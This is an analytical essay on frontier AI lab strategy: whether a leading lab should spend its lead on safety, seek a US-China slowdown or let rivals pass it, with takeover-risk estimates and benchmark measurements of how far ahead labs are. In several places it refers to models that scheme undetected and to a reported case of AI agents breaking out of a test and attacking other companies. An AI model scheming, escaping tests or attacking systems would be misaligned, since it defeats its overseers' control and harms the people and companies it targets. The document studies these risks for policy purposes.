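The managers supply both numbers in that comparison, and the roadmap assumes they are inclined to go ahead. Almost any lab can tell itself that its rival is more reckless, and if several labs do so, each will accept a terrible risk to keep the others from getting there first. The roadmap seems to acknowledge this problem. It discusses the option of the leader stopping and letting itself be overtaken, and says that a company would be very unlikely to choose this but that it might look like the obviously right choice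 in hindsight.

They also advise a lab that catches its own models scheming to tell the public, keep records good enough to convince sceptical outsiders, and use the evidence to press for an international agreement. But they think governments might still be unconvinced, or unable to coordinate. The lab would then have to be ready to keep using models it had repeatedly caught misbehaving.

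## The case for keeping the lead

A leader that follows either of these plans gives up most of its lead. Others think a careful lab should stay in front as long as its rivals keep going. Many of them would welcome an industry-wide slowdown. They object to one lab slowing down alone, because less careful labs might then build the same systems first.

The best-known statement of this view is in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful ones could no longer study safety properly. It added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

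### What a careful lab could lose

A safety team at a leading lab can examine the most capable model's internal workings, retrain it, and experiment on altered copies. A team at a lab that has fallen behind can usually study a rival's model only through whatever access the rival sells. If dangerous behaviour appears first in the strongest models, the trailing team will see it late and have fewer ways to investigate it. Its budget may also shrink, because the customers who help pay for the computing power that safety research needs can switch to a better model.

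Influence is harder to measure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that when many developers can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously. Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", is to adopt responsible practices and let competition push other companies to copy them. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies usually become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages.

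The scaling policy itself is evidence that this can work. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But most people at the time regarded OpenAI's GPT-4 as the strongest model, so Anthropic had this influence without a clear lead. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, makes the general point that a company can race to the top from second or joint first place. Similarly, the arguments from access and revenue are good reasons not to fall a year behind, but a lab that spends five months of a six-month lead is still at the front.

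A stronger objection to spending a lead is that careless developers would then set the pace. This depends on how much slowing down raises a careless rival's chance of building dangerous AI first. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful lab has an 80% chance of being first and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is. A careless rival has the other 20%, and a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is first. The total risk is 14%. By slowing down, the careful lab could halve its own risk to 5%. The total would rise to 20% if the rival's chance of being first rose to 60%, but fall to 12.5% if the rival's chance rose only to 30%. In this example, slowing down reduces the total as long as the rival's chance stays below 36%, so the objection is strong for a lab with a short lead and much weaker for a lab with a long one.

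These sums also assume that only the first system matters. If the careless rival builds its own dangerous AI three months later, the world still faces that danger. Coming first helps only if the careful lab uses those three months to stop the rival, strengthen defences, or develop safety methods the rival will accept.

### What Anthropic had promised before

Anthropic's 2023 policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each would require. Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, the promise always had an exception. At first Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that it was likely to cause a global catastrophe. The second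 version, from October 2024, allowed this if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic's promise to pause already depended on what rivals did, but the company had put that condition in a footnote. Williams and Freund think the company gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct that impression. Some critics go further and argue that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can rewrite the commitment once it becomes hard to keep.

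In version 3.0 Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it will keep its protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, but security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves from stealing a highly capable model is now only a recommendation for the industry. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards that it could weaken if competitors lagged, and it now begins with weaker ones that it strengthens if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

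Anthropic (2026) explained that its old thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because stronger models were available by the time it finished. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, the evidence was weak and the federal government was more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Anthropic also thought that some higher-level safeguards might be impossible without collective action, citing the research organisation RAND, which considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

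Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, thought the old policy also gave Anthropic a bad incentive. If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold meant adopting ruinous safeguards or stopping, staff would be under pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He expected that a company pausing alone in the current political climate would look alarmist and encourage its competitors, some of whom would treat the pause as an opportunity. He also argued that the leader of a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. That gives even a lab no more careful than its rivals a reason to keep a lead, although the rivals may suspect it of wanting to freeze the race while it is winning.

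Critics of the change replied that a lab is careful only if it acts carefully. If it cuts safety work to speed up and match a careless rival, it becomes more like that rival, and it matters less which of them comes first. In the example above, if the careful lab's own risk rose from 10% to 25%, most of the reason to prefer that it win would be gone.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. They also thought an actual pause would have been a credible warning that might have prompted others to act. They became more positive after looking at the change closely. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also valued its new commitment to publish regular reports on the risks of its models,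 including some that it uses only internally. But they noted that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work, and that if this is a collective action problem, the company should push harder for regulation.

### The condition about a "significant lead"

Anthropic did retain a narrower promise to delay. It applies if the company has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

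This is close to a promise to spend the lead. If Anthropic were six months ahead, it would stop at the threshold and work on its safety argument until the argument was strong enough. If a rival nearly caught up first, the promise would lapse and Anthropic could go ahead without the argument.

The promise covers only a late slowdown, because the threshold is high. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model counted as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect in July, revised this. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress as a whole doubles in speed, probably because of automated research. If the effective scale of training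 normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold. In progress-months, this is roughly a research pace of two.

Anthropic would not count a case where automation merely kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, because it thinks such a trend might well continue without accelerating. But AI systems would be doing much more of the work, so people could lose track of the research in that case too, and the promise would not require a delay.

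Anthropic also does not say how many months make a lead significant. It will judge this itself, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition applies. Rivals do not always release their best models, so a lab that believes it is eight months ahead may be unable to rule out an equally strong model inside another company. A lab that wanted to be cautious about AI risk would treat this doubt as a reason for care, but the policy does not oblige Anthropic to delay unless there is clear evidence of a significant lead.

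If every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to match them and to delay if it has to. It makes no promise to delay if a close rival is careless. If it goes ahead in that case because others pose the same risk anyway, and it judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain what it did to encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

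Anthropic remains free to slow down in other circumstances. Anthropic (2026) added a sentence saying so in April, calling it a clarification, and by July the policy also stated that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises do not cover. The company's managers at the time would therefore decide whether to pause in those cases.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. It must first confirm the release, publicly acknowledge that it is lowering its safeguards, and judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's clause addresses a different situation, namely how long to wait when no rival is near. Standards can still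 fall under OpenAI's rule. If several labs followed it, each new release with weaker protections could allow the others to weaken theirs.

### Chips and ideas that pile up during a pause

Opponents of the 2023 pause letter argued that progress would jump when the pause ended. That objection applies even if every lab stops. People who work on AI call the chips and ideas that pile up during a pause an overhang.

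Suppose a lab trains a new model every six months, each with four times the effective computing power of the one before, counting both more chips and better methods. After a two-year pause, it could train a model with 256 times the effective computing power of its last one. Without the pause, it would have built three models in between, and its staff could have found faults in each before moving on. If dangerous abilities emerge within that range, the lab that paused would encounter them all at once. Delay also makes people wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI, a loss that Bostrom has tried to weigh against the risks.

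The objection is much weaker against a single lab that spends a lead of months. Its rivals keep building the intermediate models, so the world still encounters them one at a time, and the lab can learn from any faults found in them. Even a full year's pause would skip only one of the lab's own models, rather than three. An agreed pause could also end gradually, with a limit on how much larger each new model may be, though a lab acting alone would find this harder with a rival close behind.

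### A lead that nobody spends

A surgical pause, on the brink of dangerous AI, would leave less time for chips to pile up than one that began today, and by then it might be easier to show governments evidence of danger. So someone can accept the argument against stopping now and still favour stopping later. Anthropic's remaining promise fits this position, since it lets the company keep its lead until a model is highly capable and only then requires a delay.

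But the pressures against slowing down will probably be stronger by then. A month's lead now wins a lab some customers. Once AI systems can speed up research several times over, a month's lead might decide which company builds far more powerful AI first, and a careful lab could argue more convincingly than ever that it must not let a careless one win. Managers who had made this argument at every earlier stage would need an unusually good reason to abandon it.

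If leading labs never wait before training their next models, their lead does little against the danger of a misaligned system. A lab that stays six months ahead but always trains its next model as soon as it can will reach that danger exactly as fast as it would with no lead. Leading labs do sometimes wait. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic put off early training of its next model by six weeks in November 2026. Anthropic's policy would still allow it to resume, even without a strong safety argument, once it no longer believed its lead was significant.

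## The case for an agreed slowdown, or for being overtaken

Greenblatt and Larsen wrote their roadmap for a company that gets no help from governments. They and their four co-writers on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would rather not depend on any company's lead. They prefer Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to slow down and each can check that the other complies. They subtitled the report "The least bad plan we currently know of". Larsen told Axios that he wanted the development of superintelligence to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

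### What *AI 2040* has against spending the lead

Eli Lifland, another of the six, estimated how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029. In *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), the Japanese consultant Ryuta Hamamoto reports his figures alongside the writers' odds that each plan will happen.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Odds that it happens |
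|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | about 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI projects, then spend the longer lead on safety | about 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: buy time with domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading lab spends some of its lead | about 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race | about 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland estimates that spending a lead (Plan C) cuts the risk of takeover from 75% to 60%, and that an agreement (Plan A) cuts it to 28%. He is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. The gain from spending a lead is surprisingly large, since Plan C lengthens the dangerous period by only about a tenth of a year. So although Lifland prefers an agreement, his estimates imply that a few extra weeks at the right time are worth having.

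The writers nevertheless call Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan". They think a few months is too little time for small, hurried safety teams that tend to overrate their own work. In their version of Plan C, the leading lab pauses reluctantly and its competitors catch up. The companies then tell the president that they can spend 20% of their computing power on safety and still move comfortably faster than China, and automated research resumes.

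The writers disagree about how dangerous this would be. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of a takeover under Plan C at about 70%, while Greenblatt puts it at about 20%, so the roadmap's two authors are at opposite ends of the range. Greenblatt's figure is close to 19%, the lowest risk that any of the writers gives for Plan A. The two sets of figures may rest on different assumptions. If they are comparable, Greenblatt thinks an agreement would hardly reduce the risk of takeover, and he must prefer Plan A for some other reason.

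Another reason to prefer Plan A is the risk of concentrated power. Even a perfectly aligned AI would have to be aligned to somebody, and a chief executive or president who controlled the only superintelligence could use it to become a dictator. A wider lead would make this easier, because nobody else would have a comparable AI. Safety work during a pause would not remove this risk. Under Plan A, several companies in several countries would reach the same level together.

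The writers also fear war. They expect China, Russia, India and others to realise at some point that the United States is about to automate AI research, and to fear economic and military domination. Those governments would then have a reason to sabotage the leading project before it finishes. A country that is a year ahead might therefore have less than a year to use. Its rivals might hack or attack its data centres, and a long pause on the brink of a dangerous model would give them more time to do so. Plan B has the same weakness, because in that scenario the United States starts with cyberattacks to widen its lead and the conflict escalates to physical sabotage.

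This argument applies to leads between countries, since an American lab six months ahead of another American lab has little reason to fear a military attack from it. The threat of sabotage also depends on rivals knowing how far along the leader is, which a secretive lab might hide for a while. *AI 2040* proposes a way to use the threat. Under its Plan A, each country would build its new data centres where its rival could easily reach them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that both countries would lose them if the agreement collapsed.

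### Why a few months may not be enough

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo doubts that a short pause would be enough, because a scheming model would give its developers no visible failures to learn from until it was too late. He expects developers to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, sometimes to restart a training run with a different design. Safeguards can also take time. If an aligned model needs more computing power, for example, it takes longer to train. A lab with a six-month lead would still be ahead after one three-month delay of this kind, but behind after three.

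He doubts that people could solve alignment without AI even in ten years. He finds it plausible that the work would take a few years with a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people. An agreed slowdown would therefore end with AI doing most of the research. But people would have much longer to find out whether the AI systems were trustworthy, and the pause could continue if the systems were not. A leader acting alone has to decide whether to trust them by the time its lead runs out, whatever it has found.

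A decade-long pause, like a shorter one, helps only if researchers find tests that can detect scheming. Kokotajlo hopes for better ways to read a model's internal workings, and for separately trained AI systems that can monitor one another. He thinks alignment is probably solvable if governments carry out Plan A really well.

### The case for a halt

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, think even Plan A goes too far. They believe developers barely understand their systems and have no robust way to steer them. Nate Soares of MIRI, whose comments appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects that people working with AI on alignment would probably "converge on wrong answers". He thinks the honest conclusion would be that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything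 like current methods, and he doubts people would accept that conclusion.

If Soares is right, the length of a lead hardly matters. A team that spends twelve months reaching the wrong answer may end up more confident but no safer. Soares still sees some value in attempting Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades governments to halt.

Plan S in *AI 2040* is a halt. Governments would track most AI chips, stop large training runs and ban research into better algorithms, while existing models stayed in use. Its supporters accept that this would forgo useful AI and give up the American lead. Hamamoto reports that *AI 2040* is "sympathetic" to Plan S and considers that it might be better than its own plan. Its concern is that the halt would collapse within a decade or so. By then, alignment researchers would have learned less because they had no better models to study, and more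 computing power would be available for a new race. Kokotajlo thinks that after a failed agreement countries might race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before, which is why Plan A includes ways to destroy data centres built after the deal.

Neither plan leaves the timing to one company. The choice between them depends on whether researchers could learn enough from somewhat more capable models to justify building them, and on how long the United States and China could keep an agreement.

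### Why labs say they cannot slow down alone

Employees of the leading labs have begun to ask for an agreement too. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees, including senior executives, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. They warned that automated research might accelerate AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. They did not call for an immediate slowdown, but asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for one.

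According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the statement. Soares thought the statement was too soft. He pointed out that better security and oversight, which it mentions as uses for the extra time, would help little against an AI that was already improving itself.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. The comparison fits labs that are nearly level. A lab six months ahead can slow down for five months and still finish first, so it would not face the dilemma until its lead was almost gone. If leading labs feel unable to slow down at all, either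 their leads are very short or they want more from a lead than to finish first, such as customers and investment.

Amodei (2026) went further than the statement in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He was worried that AI had begun to help build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test in July and attacked other companies. He believes "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

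Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* notes that Anthropic would take only the first step on its own. Evaluators could confirm that a company was keeping its promises, but they would not slow it down. Amodei needs the other companies for that, and he warned that some forms of coordination between them are legally difficult without government support.

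In 2025 Amodei wanted to use part of a lead over China for interpretability research, and he doubted that companies would slow down even within democratic countries. By September 2026 he was asking those companies to slow down together. A joint slowdown would deal with American rivals, which a lead over China does not slow.

But he still needs a lead over China, because he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake, and he continues to support chip controls. If American labs agreed to delay the most dangerous models by a year while Chinese labs kept their old pace, the Americans would have to start at least a year ahead. Yet Anthropic itself put the gap at "several months" or more in 2026. His extra year or two therefore requires a much longer lead or Chinese participation, unless an American slowdown would also slow China. The roadmap suggested it might, and Kokotajlo thinks it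 would, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but observes that when Anthropic called for a slowdown, it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Limits that kept every company in its current position would suit it well. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. His objection is a reason for someone other than the leader to set the limits, but it doesn't weaken the case for having them.

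### Letting a rival overtake

Under Plan A, companies would publish nearly all their research, including their alignment methods, and competitors would catch up, which the leader of a race normally tries to prevent. Without an agreement, a lab could still do part of this: stop making its models more capable, let its rivals pass it, and give them all its safety research. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that a company would choose this.

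The managers in the earlier example put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if they handed over and 70% if a careless rival got there first, but they assumed that the rival would get no help. If the lab stopped and its safety work brought the rival's risk below 50%, the world would be safer with the lab in second place. That would mean cutting the rival's risk by a little under a third.

A lab that stopped could also move staff and computing power from making models more capable to safety research. The new leader would have one fewer competitor close behind, so it might feel able to slow down. Giving up first place would also warn the public in a way that is hard to dismiss as marketing.

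There are serious objections to letting rivals take the lead. The rival in this example is careless, and careless companies are the least likely to adopt methods that slow them down. If there are several rivals, the lab has to persuade all of them. Its research may also become out of date as the others build models that fail in new ways. Some safety methods also make models more useful, so sharing them could speed up the lab's rivals. A lab that fell a year behind could not easily regain the lead if its rivals ignored its advice.

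A lab can publish its safety research without stopping, so the value of that research alone doesn't justify being overtaken. Stopping must also either remove the danger from the lab's own next model or produce much more safety research than the lab would otherwise have done. The case for stopping is most plausible for a lab that thinks its own next step is nearly as dangerous as its rival's, and whose safety methods take little enough time and effort for a hurried competitor to use. A lab that puts its own risk at 10% and its rival's at 70% would need to remove six-sevenths of the rival's risk just to bring it down to its own level, which is hard to imagine.

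### If no agreement comes in time

Supporters of spending a lead can accept most of this and still reply that a company has to plan for governments doing nothing. *AI 2040* gives its own Plan A at most a 15% chance of happening. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's call, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping described it as a "Cold War playbook". Both governments may change their minds after a worse incident, but a company cannot count on it.

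An agreement could also come too late. In the scenario, the United States and China reach one in 2029, a year before AI would otherwise have automated research. Kokotajlo now thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will automate research by the end of 2028. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, says the technology for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to get ready. If work on it doesn't start until a crisis, inspectors may not be able to use it in time.

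The agreement could still fail after it was signed. Alexander notes that the nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before expiring in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He also expects about 1.5% of chips to escape the inspectors. A passage from the scenario, quoted in the LessWrong version of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, gives a hidden project about a 10% chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. It puts the chance that the agreement will have collapsed or badly weakened by then at more like 50%. If that happened, the countries would again depend on their leads, most of which Plan A would have let disappear.

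A lead can help bring about an agreement. The writers think China might sign partly because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. But measures that lengthen a national lead can make an agreement harder to reach. Amodei asked for tighter chip controls in the same essay as his proposal, and the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers".

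In August 2026 the AI Futures Project moved towards a plan that does not have to wait for China. According to Hamamoto, it suggested that the United States might regulate its own labs first and seek an international agreement afterwards. One option would let labs automate research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. Because every American lab would slow down together, none would lose its lead to a domestic rival that kept going. Lifland's estimates for this kind of plan, called C+, are only five points better than for a lab slowing down alone, but the AI Futures Project thinks it is more likely to happen than a deal with China.

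## How large the leads are now

Judging by public models, the leading lab in late 2026 is a few weeks to three months ahead of the next company. American labs as a group are probably six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. Both estimates leave out the labs' models that outsiders can't test.

### Between companies

The most useful public yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines models' scores on many standard tests, called benchmarks. A single benchmark isn't useful for long, because the best models tend to max it out within one to three years. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its general capability. Because models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks, Epoch can estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, giving more weight to the most informative benchmarks. A model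 needs at least four results to get a score. The scale has no maximum and its units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a one-point gap corresponds to a lead of roughly 26 days.

OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4 in February 2024. First place then changed hands 17 times by June 2026, and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

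A model typically stays in front for seven weeks, and the one that overtakes it often comes from the same company. From March to June 2026, for example, OpenAI led with GPT-5.4 Pro and then with GPT-5.5 Pro, which it released seven weeks later. The website Globaia, using Epoch's data, counts only 12 times since GPT-4 that the record passed from one lab to another. Excluding GPT-4's year in the lead, a company has stayed in front for nearly three months on average.

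The leads are small. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 became the first Anthropic model to lead in two years, with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160, ProPakistani reported. By September OpenAI led again. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 164. The June lead equals about four weeks of progress and the September lead about seven. Neither is much larger than the measurement error. In the spring Epoch put GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4, with a confidence interval from 155.8 to 167.5, so some of the 17 changes of leader may be noise.

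The order has since changed again. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which has its own scale, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November and took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November and took second place. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at about 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, so the three companies were within five points of one another.

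Which of them leads also depends on the test. In September GPT-6 Astra was ahead in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 beat it in software engineering by 167 to 164. Software engineering probably matters more for automated research. OpenAI claims GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that OpenAI's model was scored on all 122 tasks and Anthropic's on only 113.

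Globaia now gives the record on Epoch's index as 174, eight points above GPT-6 Astra's score in September. At the old rate of 26 days per point, that is nearly seven months of progress. Epoch refits the index as results come in, but says this changes existing scores only slightly. If progress has sped up, each point now takes less time, and a rival could close a two-point gap in less than seven weeks.

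### Between closed and open models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. Any company or government with enough chips can start from the best of these open-weight models. How far they trail the best closed models therefore limits the leader's lead over a well-funded newcomer.

Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight model lagged behind the best model in the world on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It counted back to the latest date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, up from three in an earlier study covering 2023 to October 2025.

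This method favors the follower because it counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of the simulations that Epoch uses to represent the uncertainty in its scores. When Epoch required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The gap in scores averaged eight points, or nearly seven months at the usual rate, which supports the longer figure.

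Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows why the choice of rule matters. It scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so on a strict comparison Kimi was at least five months behind. But Kimi's confidence interval ran from 148 to 159, so the looser rule counts it as level with some models newer than Gemini 3 Pro.

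On cyber tasks the UK's AI Security Institute has estimated a similar lag, of four to seven months.

### Between the United States and China

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but some Chinese labs now keep their best models closed, so the gap between American and Chinese models has to be measured separately from the gap between closed and open ones. Anthropic's estimate of "several months" or more is vague and comes from a company that wants tighter controls on China. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

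The US government's estimate is similar. In April 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, then one of China's strongest models, to be about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Inc. Russia. It also found that the model cost less to use than OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. The lower price helps DeepSeek win customers, but it doesn't show that the model is close to the frontier.

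Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence dispute the size of the gap. They calculated that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% in October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. That model scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, against 83.4 for the best Anthropic model. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) adds that only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese, and that one of the analysts cautioned that such rankings shift.

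A 3% gap in test scores can still mean a long lead in time. Suppose the best score on a test rises from 81 to 83 over eight months because few of its questions still separate strong models. A lab eight months behind would trail by only two points. The shrinking percentage gaps in Bloomberg's figures could mean that Chinese labs are catching up, or that the strongest models' scores are bunching near the top of the test.

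Artificial Analysis' index shows a much wider gap. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Fable 5.2 scores 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, which is 28% lower. Some of this gap also comes from the test itself, because Artificial Analysis had recently added benchmarks on which Chinese models do slightly worse. The article cites an Epoch estimate that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

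The gap between American and Chinese models may soon widen. The US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies, and Reuters reported that Zhipu had postponed releases because it had less computing power. American labs have also made their models harder to copy. Tom's Hardware says these changes could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. In September, Mozilla estimated a gap of three to six months for open-weight models.

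### What public rankings leave out

Epoch can only score models that enough outsiders have tested, and it acknowledges that leading labs don't always release their best ones. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Its best model in Epoch's scores that month, Claude Opus 4.7, was about three points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. In June Anthropic launched Fable 5, which it described as a model of the same class as Mythos, made safe for general use. Fable 5 scored 161. If Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5, Anthropic was probably already ahead in April, when the public ranking put it more than two months behind.

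Outsiders can't correct for the leader's unreleased models by adding a few months to its position, because its rivals hold models back too. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, and the model has found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. Epoch's database lists Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" as unreleased and gives no score for it. The leader's best unreleased model may be better than its rival's, or the rival may have already caught up.

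Release dates can also distort the lead between two labs that publish everything. Suppose one lab finishes a model in January and tests it until April, while its rival finishes an equally good model in May and releases it the same day. The first lab was four months ahead, but the releases are only one month apart. Release dates understate the lead of a lab that tests its models for longer than its rival does, and overstate the lead of a lab that tests them for less time.

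Developers can also tune models to do well on popular tests. Epoch thinks open-weight developers do this more aggressively, because their models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones. If so, the true gap between open and closed models is wider than four to six months.

A lead on Epoch's index may also be a poor guide to which lab will first build a model that can replace its researchers. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

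All these estimates also measure past progress. A four-month lag means that today's best open model matches the frontier of four months ago. A lab planning to spend its lead needs to know how long the follower will take to catch up, which will also be four months only if the follower keeps up its past pace.

### How a lead leaks

Followers don't have to rediscover everything the leaders know, because the leaders publish some of it. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.8 on Epoch's index, two days before it launched GPT-5, which scored 150. The gap of about nine points put the published model roughly eight months behind OpenAI's best. Followers publish too. In September 2026 DeepSeek released the source code of its software for Huawei's AI chips, which should make it easier for other Chinese labs to do without American chips. But Anthropic observed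 in May that Chinese labs seemed to be moving away from open publication and keeping their best models to themselves.

Rivals can also learn from a model's answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and train their own on them. It cites a former ByteDance researcher, who said Chinese labs used this distillation to avoid building their own supply of training data. Several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress depends on it. If stopping distillation added the seven months that Fist and Khan cite, the American lead would roughly double. Anthropic also points out that distillation takes a lot of computing power, so chip controls make it harder. American labs have some defences too, such as hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning. According to The Information, DeepSeek now has to deal with these measures.

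Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them, including knowledge of failed ideas, which papers rarely report. In 2025 Meta, whose latest models had disappointed, recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new laboratory. The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, when the best public model had 157.7. Meta was then about ten weeks behind. Outsiders can't tell how much of that recovery came from the new hires and how much from Meta's enormous spending on chips.

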